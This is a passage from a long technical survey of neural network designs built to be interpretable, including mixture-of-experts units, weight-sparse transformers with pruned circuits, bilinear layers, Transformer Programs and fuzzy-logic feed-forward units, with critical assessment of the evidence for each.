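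On simple patterns, such as years that begin with 2, codes had over 30 percent higher average precision than the best neurons. But the researchers chose codes that already looked simple, so the result doesn't show what the typical code is like. In the state machine model, they could find no pattern in some codes, and most codes were never active. Gao and colleagues note that codebooks remain untested in large models.

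### Experts as readable units

A mixture-of-experts model replaces a feed-forward layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. The output is

sum over chosen experts i of g_i V_i σ(U_i x)

where x is the token's vector, U_i and V_i are the two weight matrices of expert i, σ is a function such as ReLU, and g_i is the weight the router gives the expert. Developers use this design mainly to save computation, but it also offers a new kind of unit. If the router sends a token to an expert for chemistry, that choice is itself readable.

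Typical models have only a few dozen experts per layer, so each expert has to handle many unrelated subjects. Two designs from 2025 address this problem in different ways.

MoE-X, by Xingyi Yang and colleagues, keeps the neuron as the unit. It builds on the fact that a mixture of experts is equivalent to one very wide feed-forward layer in which the neurons of all unchosen experts are zero. If the router picks two of 8 experts with 1,000 neurons each, at least 6,000 of the 8,000 neurons are off. MoE-X also makes activations sparse inside each expert, and unlike an ordinary router, its router favours the experts whose activations would be sparsest for the current token. The researchers tested the neurons on ordinary text and on chess, where the position of the pieces gives them known features to look for, and reported better interpretability than with sparse autoencoders. Favouring sparse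 activations does not directly prevent a neuron from having two rare meanings, so the case for single meanings depends on those tests.

### How Monet gets 262,144 experts

In *MONET*, Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025) made the experts small and numerous enough to interpret. Their model, Monet, has 262,144 experts in every layer. Storing that many separately would take too much memory. They estimate that a million single-neuron experts would need 4.3 billion weights per layer in a model whose vectors have 2,048 numbers.

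Monet instead builds its experts from interchangeable halves. In the simpler of its two versions, a layer stores 512 bottom halves and 512 top halves, and any bottom can go with any top:

E_ij(x) = V_j σ(U_i x + b_i) + c_j

Here U_i and b_i belong to bottom half i, and V_j and c_j belong to top half j. The layer stores 512 bottom halves and 512 top halves, or 1,024 in total, which combine to form 512 × 512 = 262,144 different experts. Quadrupling the number of experts would only double the number of halves. The second version splits each expert into left and right halves and performs somewhat better.

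The router scores bottoms and tops separately, and the weight of expert (i, j) is the product of the two scores. During training, one extra loss spreads use evenly over the halves, and another favors scores that put most of the weight on a single half.

The experts aren't independent of each other, so their large number is a little misleading. All 512 experts with the same bottom half compute the same activations and differ only in what they do with them. The router also can't give weight to experts (1, 1) and (2, 2) without giving weight to (1, 2) and (2, 1). For example, if it gives bottoms 1 and 2 a weight of 0.5 each and does the same for tops 1 and 2, all four combinations get a weight of 0.25. Monet runs several routers side by side, which loosens this restriction, but an expert is still closer to a pair of settings than to a separate module.

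### Testing whether Monet's experts have one meaning

Park and colleagues used three kinds of evidence. They first listed the tokens to which the router assigned each expert most strongly. One expert's list consisted of names of U.S. states, and another's of chemical formulas and similar notation. Two experts responded to "Bay", one in place names such as "Bay Area" and the other in "Bayesian", so the router's choice depends on context. But these lists have the same weakness as the SoLU ratings, since they show only the strongest cases. The labels can also fit loosely. Seven of the ten tokens on the published list for the expert labelled "Bay Areas" are "Water", mostly in the names of water authorities.

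The second test used a version of Monet trained for chat. The researchers averaged the embeddings of the tokens that activated an expert, substituted the average for a word and asked the model what that word meant. For an expert that responded to "cartilage", the answers included "a thin, flexible, and protective membrane". This is in the right area of anatomy, but a reader would probably not guess cartilage from it.

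The third test is the most informative because it changes the model. Park and colleagues took 14 subjects, such as biology and law, and assigned an expert to a subject if the router used it at least twice as often there as in any other. On average, around 2 percent of experts qualified for each subject. Switching off a subject's experts mostly lowered scores in that subject. OLMoE, an ordinary mixture-of-experts model, had no specialised experts by the same criterion.

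This is good evidence that Monet separates subjects, which is a weaker property than monosemanticity. An expert used only for biology would pass the test even if it responded to enzymes, bird migration and the names of journals. The test also doesn't show that the many experts outside the selected groups each have a single meaning.

### Ordinary mixtures of experts

*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) gives some evidence that routing makes units partly monosemantic in ordinary mixtures of experts, without a special design. The study fitted probes that could use only k neurons to detect a concept, and compared mixtures of experts with dense models, which use all their weights for every token. In a mixture of experts, one neuron often detected a concept nearly as well as many did, while probes on dense models often needed more than one neuron to do well. The gap between the two kinds of model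 was widest at k = 1, and results varied less from concept to concept in the mixtures of experts.

This is compatible with what Park and colleagues found in OLMoE. They looked for whole experts that specialise in a subject, while the 2026 study looked inside experts for single neurons that detect a concept. An expert with a thousand neurons could contain one that detects only French and another that detects only chess, but have no speciality as a whole. The title of *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (2026) suggests a third possible unit, the path a token takes through the experts.

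The probe results also show less about monosemanticity than they seem to, because a probe starts from a concept and looks for a neuron that detects it. A neuron that responds to both French and chess notation would detect French perfectly on a test set of French and English news, because the set contains no chess. So a high score for one neuron shows that the model has concentrated a concept in one place. To rule out other meanings, researchers would have to examine everything that activates the neuron, including the weak activations where SoLU's hidden features turned up.

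## Transformers with few connections

Even when a neuron has one clear meaning, it can still be hard to trace why it was active. If a transformer's residual stream has 2,048 numbers, each neuron takes all of them as input through 2,048 weights, almost none of which are exactly zero. Explaining the neuron's activity then means adding up 2,048 contributions. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025, presented at ICML 2026), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI removed most of these connections during training. For one small task, they could draw every unit and connection the model needs.

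### Missing connections and inactive units

SoLU and Codebook Features rely on activation sparsity, in which different units are active on different tokens but all the connections remain. Weight sparsity removes connections for every input. Leo Gao and colleagues count a mixture of experts as dense because, although it skips most of its weights on each token, nearly all of them are nonzero and are used on some token.

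A limit on connections discourages a model from spreading a concept over many units. Suppose five neurons depend on whether the text is inside a string. They need five weights in total if one channel of the residual stream (one of its 2,048 numbers) holds this information, but 50 if the model spreads it over ten channels.

The limit on nonzero weights also makes single channels more natural units than they are in an ordinary transformer, where one can rotate the residual stream freely. In a sparse model, a rotation would make most of the zero weights nonzero and break the limit.

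The OpenAI models combine weight sparsity with mild activation sparsity. For example, they keep only the largest quarter of the values where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. Leo Gao and colleagues found that some activation sparsity helped, but too much worsened the balance between performance and readability.

### Training with a budget of weights

Most of the models have 8 layers and read up to 256 tokens at a time. They are trained only on Python code that OpenAI's larger models wrote for them. Some of this code is deliberately simple and repetitive.

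After each training step, the program keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. For example, with a budget of two nonzero weights, a matrix containing 0.9, −0.4, 0.3 and 0.05 becomes 0.9, −0.4, 0 and 0. The next step computes updates for all four weights, so a removed connection can return. If the update moves the second weight to −0.2 and the third to 0.25, the program keeps the third and sets the second to zero.

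Training starts with every weight in use, and the number allowed shrinks steadily over the first half of the run. The sparsest models end with about one weight in 1,000 still in use.

One component stays dense, a table with a score for every pair of tokens. The model adds the row for the latest token to the logits. The table can record that an opening bracket often follows "print", so the sparse weights don't have to. The table is large, but it is easy to read because each entry concerns only two tokens.

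### Pruning down to one task

Even a sparse model can have millions of nonzero weights, so Leo Gao and colleagues studied their models one task at a time. They wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of Python code. One task is to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark. In another, the model must remember whether a variable is a set or a string, because ".add" should follow a set and "+=" a string.

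For each task, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit that could do it. A circuit consists of nodes and edges. A node is one neuron, one channel that a layer reads or writes, or one entry in an attention head's query, key or value vectors. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. A neuron that reads one channel and writes to one channel makes a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

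The search leaves the model's weights alone and gives each node i an adjustable number τ_i. If τ_i is above zero, the node works normally. Otherwise, the program fixes its activation at its average over the training text. A node that averages 3 then outputs 3 on every token, which is a typical value but contains no information about the current text. The program adjusts all the τ_i to minimise

task loss + c × (number of nodes kept)

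where c sets how much each extra node counts. Switching a node on or off is a sudden jump with no useful gradient, so the program substitutes the gradient of a smooth curve.

Finally, the program looks for the number of nodes at which the task loss just reaches a target, usually 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 percent for the right completion. The program also rescales and shifts the pruned model's logits, because pruning often leaves them badly calibrated. Leo Gao and colleagues say it is unclear whether this step is justified in general.

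### How the model closes a string

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. For example, the unfinished code `print("hello` needs a double quotation mark next. The tokenizer treats the opening bracket and quotation mark as a single token, either `("` or `('`.

Two neurons in the first feed-forward layer respond to the token that opens a string. One is positive on both (" and (', so it detects that a string has opened. The other is positive on (" and negative on (', so its sign indicates the type of quotation mark. The layer writes the two results to separate channels of the residual stream.

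An attention head in layer 10 uses the detector channel as its key and the type channel as its value. Its query at the last token is a nearly constant positive number, so the opening quotation mark, which has the largest key, scores highest. If the quotation mark scores 5 and the 19 other tokens score 0, softmax gives it e⁵ / (e⁵ + 19), or 89 percent, of the weight.

If the value is 1 for a double quotation mark, −1 for a single one and 0 for everything else, the head writes 0.89 or −0.89 to another channel at the last token. A positive number there favours closing the string with a double quotation mark, and a negative number favours a single one.

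The researchers tested whether the query is constant by fixing it at one value throughout the training text. This raised the loss 18 percent as much as setting the query to zero did, so treating it as constant leaves out a little of what the head does. On ordinary code outside the task, the output channel is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere. The researchers chose this channel as an example because it is unusually clean.

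The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 connections to the rest of the model. The circuit uses only 9 of them, so these units may well do other things.

Other circuits are less self-contained. One model determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It marks each opening bracket, an attention head averages the marks over the text so far, and a second head turns that average into a yes-or-no signal. This explanation was good enough to predict inputs on which the full model fails. But the six channels it covers have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and the parts it leaves out have another 1,217. Leo Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple and interpreted them by hand, which took about a day each.

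### Sixteen times smaller

The researchers tested whether sparse training makes circuits smaller by comparing a sparse model with a dense one that predicted code equally well. They pruned both to a range of target losses. Averaged over the tasks, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller at any given loss.

The researchers' main measure of size is the number of edges, which favours sparse models. If ten neurons read from the same ten channels, a dense circuit has 100 edges, while a sparse one has only those left after training. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) found this effect in image transformers that had weights removed after training. Their circuits contained far fewer weights only because the models did. As a share of the model's remaining weights, the circuits were at least as large as those in dense models. The language models may differ because, unlike the image models,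 they learned their task with a limited number of weights.

A circuit is sufficient if the model can do the task with every other node fixed at its average value. The pruned circuits pass this test by construction, because the search selected nodes that pass it. A circuit is necessary if the model fails when only the circuit's nodes are fixed this way. Leo Gao and colleagues found that doing so severely damaged performance. This result is better evidence than passing the sufficiency test, because the search did not select for it.

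Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) got a weaker result in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, where they trained a sparse model to compare with their own method. On two of four tasks, switching off the circuit barely reduced or even increased the model's preference for the right answer. Their model was much less sparse than OpenAI's, with about a third of its weights left, and they chose nodes by estimated importance instead of learning which to keep. The result therefore doesn't directly contradict the OpenAI paper, but it suggests that whether the circuits are necessary depends on how sparse the model is or how researchers look for them.

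### Circuits that pruning creates

In early 2026, a researcher in a fellowship programme at Anthropic repeated the experiment on short English stories and argued that pruning can produce a circuit the full model doesn't use. The model's three tasks were to choose "he" or "she" to match a name, to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names, and to end a sentence with a question mark or a full stop.

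The replication mostly reproduced the basic finding. On both pronoun tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model. On the punctuation task, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The replication counted nodes rather than weights, so this result isn't just a by-product of the sparse models having fewer weights.

The replicator then tried a nonsense task, in which the right answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 percent of the time. Matching "he" and "she" to names with the same accuracy took about 10 nodes. The model's weights were the same throughout, so the nonsense behaviour came from which nodes were switched off.

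Circuits for real tasks could also work differently from the full model. When the full model chose between "he" and "she", one attention head attended mainly to the name. In the pruned model, the same head spread its attention evenly over all the tokens. The pruned model still got the right answer because the only remaining value entries responded strongly to names and hardly at all to other words. In the punctuation circuit, one node distinguished questions from statements, which it did not do in the full model.

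These differences can lead to wrong predictions about new text. In the task with two names, every prompt used for pruning paired a man with a woman. A circuit could therefore succeed by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. The replicator ran the search 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of those 77 found only the second rule, which gives the wrong answer when both people have the same gender. The full model was right on 81 percent of such prompts, so it must have been doing something else.

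The rescaling step before the logits may be part of the explanation. Suppose the final vector is (1, 10) and only the first number counts towards the right answer. Rescaled to length 1, the vector becomes about (0.10, 1.00). If pruning reduces the second number to 1, the rescaled vector is about (0.71, 0.71), so the first number counts seven times as much even though pruning didn't change it. When the replicator kept the scaling factors at their values in the full model, the circuits became much larger. These circuits generalised better to people of the same gender in the bigger of two models but worse in the smaller one, so rescaling isn't the whole problem.

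In the OpenAI paper, Leo Gao and colleagues had already conceded that their circuits don't fully pass a stricter test called causal scrubbing. That test replaces each supposedly irrelevant activation with one from a randomly chosen text instead of its average. It also requires that activations with the same supposed meaning be interchangeable. They argued that using averages was unlikely to make circuits look better than they are, because pushing a model into an unusual state should harm its performance much more often than help it. The nonsense task is a good answer to this argument, because even if most combinations of switched-off nodes do harm, a search can find one of the few that help.

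The replication has its own weakness, because it set pruned nodes to zero instead of their average. This usually gave smaller circuits, but zero can be further than the average from a node's normal value. In hindsight, the replicator thought that using averages might have given more faithful circuits, but they would have needed about 100 nodes just to match a pronoun to a name.

Another researcher, who works on splitting a model's weights into simpler components, replied that the same problem occurs in that work. The suggested remedy was to switch off many subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, chosen at random or by an adversary. A circuit that depends on one convenient combination would then fail.

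The objection is about pruning, and the replicator said that it doesn't show whether sparse training itself is promising. It casts the most doubt on the 16-fold figure, an average over many circuits that nobody checked by hand, and less on the string-closing circuit, whose output channel has the expected meaning on ordinary code. Tools for models that are already trained can have a similar fault. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines networks that learn to imitate a model's feed-forward layers with sparse features. In a toy model whose workings the researchers knew, such a network could replace a multi-step calculation with a sum of single steps and still match the model's behaviour.

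### Explaining one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) switch off a single weight, which avoids a search for combinations. They use a broad sample of text instead of one task, and ask whether a short description is enough to predict where the weight matters.

They first set the weight to zero and measure how much the model's predictions change at each token. Then they give the places where the predictions change most to a language model, which writes 100 candidate descriptions as small Python functions. For example, a function might return "true" when the current token is "import" or "from". Each function can look at up to eight tokens on either side of the current one.

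To test a function, they leave the weight on only where the function is true, and then only where it is false. Suppose the normal loss is 2.000 and switching the weight off everywhere raises it to 2.010. If the loss is 2.001 with the weight on only where the function is true, the function accounts for 90 percent of the effect. If the loss is 2.008 with the weight on only where the function is false, those places account for 20 percent. A function passes if the first figure is at least 75 percent and the second is at most 25 percent. It must also be true for at most half of all tokens, which rules out functions that are nearly always true.

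Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested the OpenAI code model, a sparse and a dense model from the replication, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary model with 70 million weights. The table gives the share of nonzero weights with a passing description.

| Model | Same text | One new sample | Reliable over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, short stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
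| Dense, short stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The last column is the most convincing because a description has to hold reliably across different texts. It shows a clear advantage for sparse training, especially between the two story models, which have the same architecture. An earlier abstract of this work, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives higher figures of 17 to 35 percent for sparse models and 5 to 9 percent for dense ones, which match the column for one new sample.

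Even in the better sparse model, 85 percent of the nonzero weights don't pass the strictest test. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim say that the great majority of parameters have explanations, but this includes the zeros, which are easy to explain because they do nothing. The rates also depend on which language model writes the descriptions and can shift by up to 30 percentage points, although the four models always rank in the same order.

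Some of the failures probably come from the limited form of the descriptions. One weight in the string-closing circuit helps stop the model from closing a string too early. The current token alone doesn't show whether a quotation mark opens or closes a string, and the best function restricted to that token scored −0.98 on a scale where 0.75 is a pass. When functions could use tokens up to eight positions back, the best score was 0.83. A weight that depended on something further back, or on whether a phrase refers to a person, would still fail.

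Single weights can also show details that a label for the whole neuron leaves out. One neuron in the code model responds to numbers and has only nine incoming weights. Some of these weights matter for one-digit numbers, and others for two- or three-digit numbers. In the sparse story model, a neuron that seems to detect verbs of speech has positive weights for words such as "said" and "whispered" and negative ones for "thought" and "believed". But Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim acknowledge that knowing where a weight matters doesn't tell us what it computes there.

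### Bridges to dense models

Keeping sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights is still a challenge, according to the 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times the compute of dense models with comparable ability, so Leo Gao and colleagues looked for a way to use them to study existing models.

A sparse model is trained alongside an already trained dense model with the same number of layers. Before each attention and feed-forward layer, a pair of small networks called a bridge translates between the two models' residual streams. One network converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and the other does the reverse. A separate loss penalises errors in these translations.

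Training also uses hybrids of the two models. A hybrid might start in the dense model, cross a bridge before the third layer and finish in the sparse model. Its predictions should match those of the dense model alone. Other hybrids start in the sparse model and finish in the dense one. The number of possible hybrids doubles with every layer, so training uses only those with a single crossing.

In the first test, the researchers gave both models a double-quoted string. They set the sparse model's channel for quotation type to the value it would have in a single-quoted string and sent the change across the bridge. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quotation mark rose steeply. In a second test, they changed a channel that marks lines that should end in a colon because they begin with words such as "if" or "while". The dense model became more likely to put a colon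 after "return True", though the effect was weaker.

So the bridges can find directions that control the dense model's behaviour. They don't show that the dense model computes its answer with the same circuit, and the tests covered only two tasks in one four-layer dense model. For the dense model, a bridge is also a post-hoc method. Leo Gao and colleagues point out that it can be viewed as a sparse autoencoder whose features are the sparse model's activations.

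Yan and colleagues start from the dense model's own weights instead. They replace each weight matrix W with a product AB, where A and B are mostly zeros. This creates new units between A and B, each connected to only a few inputs and outputs. They did this for all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices of GPT-2 Small, an older OpenAI model, and then fine-tuned the remaining weights. The resulting model's loss was 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a sparse model trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights, and it needed less than 1 percent as much text. In a version of GPT-2 with only some of its matrices replaced, four of six important units in a circuit for comparing numbers responded to numbers, quantities or measurements. The other two responded to syntax or names, and the researchers warn against assuming that every unit has one meaning.

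Ordinary neurons may already be good enough for some purposes. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues report that feed-forward neurons in dense models are as sparse a set of units as sparse autoencoder features, and they use these neurons to trace circuits. But each of these neurons has thousands of incoming weights, while the number neuron in the sparse code model has nine.

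## Layers that can be read as formulas or programs

Even in a transformer with few connections, researchers have to run text through the model to find out when a neuron matters. Some models are designed so that a person could skip this step and read what a layer does from its weights alone, just as one can see what y = 3x + 2 does from the numbers 3 and 2.

### Why ordinary weights are hard to read

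An ordinary feed-forward layer also has an exact formula, but the formula doesn't simplify. For example, in a neuron that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), raising x₁ from 0 to 1 has no effect on the output if x₂ is 0, but raises it from 0 to 1 if x₂ is 1. The weight on x₁ is the same either way, so the weight alone doesn't determine the effect of x₁. The effect also depends on x₂, and only data can show which values of x₂ occur alongside x₁.

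Without an activation function, a layer's neurons could be combined into a single matrix. For example, two neurons that compute 2x₁ and 3x₁ together contribute 5x₁. But ReLU(x₁ − 1) + ReLU(x₁ − 2) can't be reduced to one term. A ReLU layer with 3,072 neurons, as many as each feed-forward layer in GPT-2 Small has, stays a sum of 3,072 terms, and the input determines which are zero. According to *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), interpretability researchers have historically treated feed-forward layers as irreducible for this reason.

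### Bilinear layers

A layer with no activation function at all could compute only linear functions, which is too little for a language model. A bilinear layer instead multiplies pairs of linear functions. Sharkey suggested in 2023 that this would make layers easier to interpret, and Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, developed the idea. The layer has two input matrices, W and V, and computes

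g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

where ⊙ multiplies the entries in matching positions. A third matrix then turns g(x) into the layer's output, as in an ordinary layer. If w and v are the rows of W and V that belong to one neuron, its activation is

(w·x)(v·x) = sum over i and j of w_i v_j x_i x_j

Every term is a number times a product of two inputs, so the terms of different neurons can be added together. For any output direction u, such as the direction that favours "good", the whole layer reduces to one table of numbers Q:

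output along u = sum over i and j of Q_ij x_i x_j

This is called a quadratic form. It is exact, and a researcher can calculate Q from the weights without any text. The table is large, however. With 768 inputs, it has 295,296 different entries for each output direction. Pearce and colleagues shorten it by finding its eigenvectors, which are directions v₁, v₂, … at right angles to each other that turn the double sum into a single one:

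output along u = sum over i of λ_i (v_i·x)²

Each eigenvalue λ_i gives the size and sign of its direction's effect. If only a few eigenvalues are large, a few directions explain most of the output.

Suppose x₁ is 1 after a negation such as "not" and 0 otherwise. Let x₂ be 1 if earlier layers favour a negative word such as "bad" and −1 if they favour a positive word such as "good". A neuron that computes x₁x₂ has two eigenvectors, (0.71, 0.71) with eigenvalue 0.5 and (0.71, −0.71) with eigenvalue −0.5.

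| Input (x₁, x₂) | First eigenvector's term | Second eigenvector's term | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), negation only | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| (0, 1), negative word only | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| (1, 1), both | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, −1), negation and positive word | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Either input alone activates both eigenvectors equally, so their terms cancel. If the output direction favours "good", then after "not" the neuron changes an expected "bad" to "good" and an expected "good" to "bad".

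### Negation in a small language model

Pearce and colleagues found nearly this arrangement in a six-layer model trained on children's stories. One output feature in the fourth layer makes words such as "good", "safe" and "nice" more likely after a negation. Two eigenvalues of its table stand out, 0.62 and −0.66. The entries that pair negation features with negative-word features are large and positive, while the entries for either kind alone are almost zero, so the output feature needs both. The weights of this one layer show how the model handles the "not", which a Backpack would leave to the opaque transformer that sets its sense weights.

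Pearce and colleagues needed text as well as weights to find the circuit. They took the output direction and input features from sparse autoencoders, which need text for training and for naming their features. They also chose the example by hand. The two main eigenvectors predict the output feature's activation with a correlation of 0.66, which leaves more than half of its variation unexplained.

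A wider test covered this model and two larger ones, which have 12 and 16 layers and were trained on web text. At tokens where a feature was active, one eigenvector predicted its strength with an average correlation of about 0.65. With two eigenvectors, most features had a correlation above 0.75. Training the sparse autoencoders for longer improved the match sharply, so the match depends on the dictionary they learn as well as on the bilinear layer.

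Reading from weights alone works best in shallow networks, where the outputs already have names. In one puzzle, a classifier of handwritten digits had to output "true" for pictures that resembled either a secret image of a 1 or its photographic negative. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear version and found one large eigenvalue, whose eigenvector was enough to perform the task. A single direction can cover both cases because squaring turns both a strong match and a strong mismatch into a large number.

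Models with bilinear layers predict text about as well as models with ordinary ones, but stacking the layers makes the formula much harder to use. The output of a second bilinear layer contains products of four inputs, and that of a third contains products of eight. After 12 layers, the products can have 4,096 factors, not counting attention. The formula is still exact but too complex to understand by reading, so researchers analyse one layer at a time and need to know what its inputs and outputs represent. Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that an eigenvector is not guaranteed to have a single meaning.

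B-cos networks, which researchers have adapted to language models, shrink a unit's output unless the input points in nearly the same direction as the unit's weights. This lets a linear formula explain each prediction. Kolmogorov-Arnold networks put a learned curve on every connection. A person can plot these curves, but Gao and colleagues cite evidence that the networks become slow and unstable to train as they grow.

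### Transformers that convert to Python

In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) made an entire model readable, rather than working one layer at a time. They restricted a transformer so severely that a converter can turn it into a Python program that gives the same outputs. They built on RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer.

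The residual stream of a Transformer Program is a list of named variables, each with its own block of coordinates. A variable might hold the current token or its position. Each attention head reads one variable as its query, one as its key and one as its value, and writes its result to a new variable. A table matches each query value to one key value. For example, the query *a* might match the key *a*. Some heads copy the value from the closest matching position, or from the start of the text if there is no match. Others count the matches. The feed-forward layers are lookup tables.

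In the simplest demonstration, the model reads letters and numbers and must recall which number followed a given letter. After "a1b2b2a" the answer is 1. The learned program has two heads. At every position, the first head copies the previous token, so it writes "a" at the position of the 1. At the final "a", the second head finds the position where the first head wrote "a" and copies the number there, which is 1. The program was right on every test example.

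Gradient descent can't choose directly between "read the token" and "read the position" because there are no intermediate values between them. During training, the model instead assigns each option a probability and uses random mixtures of the options. A setting called the temperature gradually falls, which brings each mixture closer to a single option. After training, the converter keeps the most probable option for each choice and writes out the code.

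Friedman and colleagues trained programs on seven small algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and checking brackets, with sequences of at most 8 or 16 tokens. Accuracy was above 99 percent on five of the tasks and lowest, at 76 percent, on ranking tokens by frequency. They also trained a program to find names of people, places and organisations in news sentences of up to 32 words. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed names and false alarms, was 76.1, compared with 70.5 for a standard transformer and 66.2 for giving each word its most common label.

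The method did worse on longer inputs and larger vocabularies, and in the hardest setting it scored more than 50 percentage points below standard transformers. For many of these tasks, people can write a Transformer Program that is always right, so Friedman and colleagues mainly attribute the errors to the training procedure. None of the programs was a general language model.

### Readable code with unclear meaning

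The code describes the model completely, which no bilinear layer or sparse circuit does, but it can still be hard to understand. A program for sorting has about 300 lines and combines many rules of thumb, whereas a person would write a short general procedure. For example, one of its heads looks for a 1 when the position is early and a 4 when it is late, which makes those digits more likely there.

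The variables can be unclear too. In the program for names, a word is more likely to be a place if the previous word belongs to a learned group that includes "at" and "In". That makes sense for those two words, but the group also contains "Saturday" and "match". Another group contains "German", "television" and "newspaper". Anyone can follow the rule "if the previous word is in group 3", but the group doesn't stand for any obvious idea.

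In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) retrained such programs and counted an answer as correct only if every token was right. Before they changed the training data, their best frequency-ranking program got 83 percent of tokens right but only 16 percent of complete answers.

Reading the code helped explain an error in a simpler task, in which the program replaces every number in a list with the number of times it occurs. One program got every test example right but returned 6 when the list was seven copies of 4. The code showed that it had counted correctly but could not output 7, because the training data contained no such answer and the program's list of possible answers stopped at 6. Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts and trained five new models, which were right on all 335,922 possible inputs of up to seven values. Checking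 every input is possible only because the tasks are tiny.

Frequency ranking was harder to explain. Given 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the program should have answered 4, 3, 1 but answered 4, 4, 1. Lee and colleagues traced the computation at the second position, where the program had correctly counted four 4s. The final step multiplies such counts by learned weights to score the possible answers.

| Contribution at the second position | Score for 3 | Score for 4 |
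|---|---|---|
| Everything except this count | 15.89 | 15.80 |
| The count of 4s | −8.58 | −1.45 |
| Total | 7.31 | 14.35 |

The table shows how the arithmetic produced the error, but not why four 4s should lower the score for 3 by 8.58, because training adjusted that weight to work together with all the others. The program has over 2,000 lines and 96 attention and feed-forward components, and Lee and colleagues did not work out its ranking method. So a person can read every line of a program, and even find the step that produced a wrong answer, without understanding the program as a whole.

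The conversion itself can also make a model much less accurate. At one point in training, a model for addition that still used mixtures got 90.5 percent of complete answers right, while the program extracted from it then got the answer digits right in only 14.2 percent of cases.

### Separate streams for tokens and context

The Transformer Program design gives each component its own place to write, and this feature is easier to carry over to language modelling than the rest of the design. *The Dual-Stream Transformer* (Kerce and Fox, 2026) uses a mild version, splitting the residual stream into two vectors that add up to the usual one. Attention writes only to the token stream, which starts as the token's embedding, and the feed-forward layers write only to the context stream, which starts at zero. Both kinds of layer can read the sum of the two streams.

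Attention takes the values it moves only from the token stream. Apart from a rescaling step, everything in that stream is therefore a weighted mixture of token embeddings that have passed through fixed matrices, somewhat like the sum in a Backpack. The name "token stream" is a little misleading, because attention also brings in context from other words.

The design also limits how attention heads mix. In an ordinary transformer of this size, a matrix with 266,256 weights can send any part of one head's output to any part of another's. In the version that Kerce and Fox recommend, each pair of heads has a single number that sets how much of one head's content the other receives. Six heads need a table of only 36 numbers, which a person can read in full. In the trained model, one head exchanged information with many of the others, and the largest numbers were in the last layers. A stricter version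 allows no mixing. These restrictions raised the loss by 2.5 to 8 percent in models with 29 million weights, trained on school materials.

The table shows how strongly heads are connected but not what passes between them. When Kerce and Fox removed each stream in turn, the loss rose by 36 percent without the token stream and by 9.5 percent without the context stream. The model evidently uses both, but the result doesn't establish what kind of information each holds.

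Kerce and Fox also multiplied the attention scores by 16, which makes each head put nearly all its attention on a single token, and the loss rose by only 16 to 27 percent. They take this as a sign that the models learned step-by-step algorithms. But the loss also rose by only 20 percent in a version with unrestricted mixing, so the limits on mixing can't be the main reason the increase was so small. The recommended version leaves the feed-forward layers as opaque as before, and they say that the architecture "does not automatically make all model behavior transparent".

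### Feed-forward units for "and" and "and not"

Oskin (2026), in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, worked on the part that the Dual-Stream Transformer leaves opaque. Fuzzy logic uses degrees of truth between 0 and 1. Each pair of units in this layer computes two such degrees from the input x,

A = sigmoid(a·x) and B = sigmoid(b·x)

and outputs A × B, meaning "A and B", and A × (1 − B), meaning "A and not B". If A is 0.9 for "this is a quotation" and B is 0.2 for "this is a heading", the outputs are 0.18 and 0.72. A bilinear neuron lacks this clear reading, since two strongly negative values such as −2 and −3 multiply to 6. A large output can then mean that both features are present or that both are absent.

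The formula shows how a unit combines A and B, but not what A and B are. Each still depends on hundreds of unlabeled numbers in the residual stream. Training also doesn't guarantee that the model uses the logic. If B stays at 0.5 regardless of the text, both outputs are half of A, and the pair acts as one ordinary neuron.

Oskin trained a model with 125 million weights in which fuzzy units took up a quarter of each feed-forward layer, and it predicted text about as well as an ordinary model. Fewer than ten of its 4,608 pairs passed a strict test for using both inputs, and nearly all of those were in the first layer. The clearest pair responds to frequent tokens such as "the" and commas, and its "and not" output picks out content words such as "Nintendo". Switching this pair off barely changed the loss, but removing the direction it detects from the layer's output did 148 times as much damage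 as removing a random direction. The model therefore relies on the feature, but many other units also carry it.

The model also used less two-input logic as training went on. In the first layer, the average of A × B fell from 0.195 to 0.087 over two passes through the training text. By contrast, Oskin trained small networks to tell whether a string of bits has an odd number of ones, and the share of units using both inputs jumped from under 1 percent to 48 percent at the moment the networks solved the task. Predicting text apparently does little to encourage two-input logic, so an architecture that allows such logic isn't enough to produce it.

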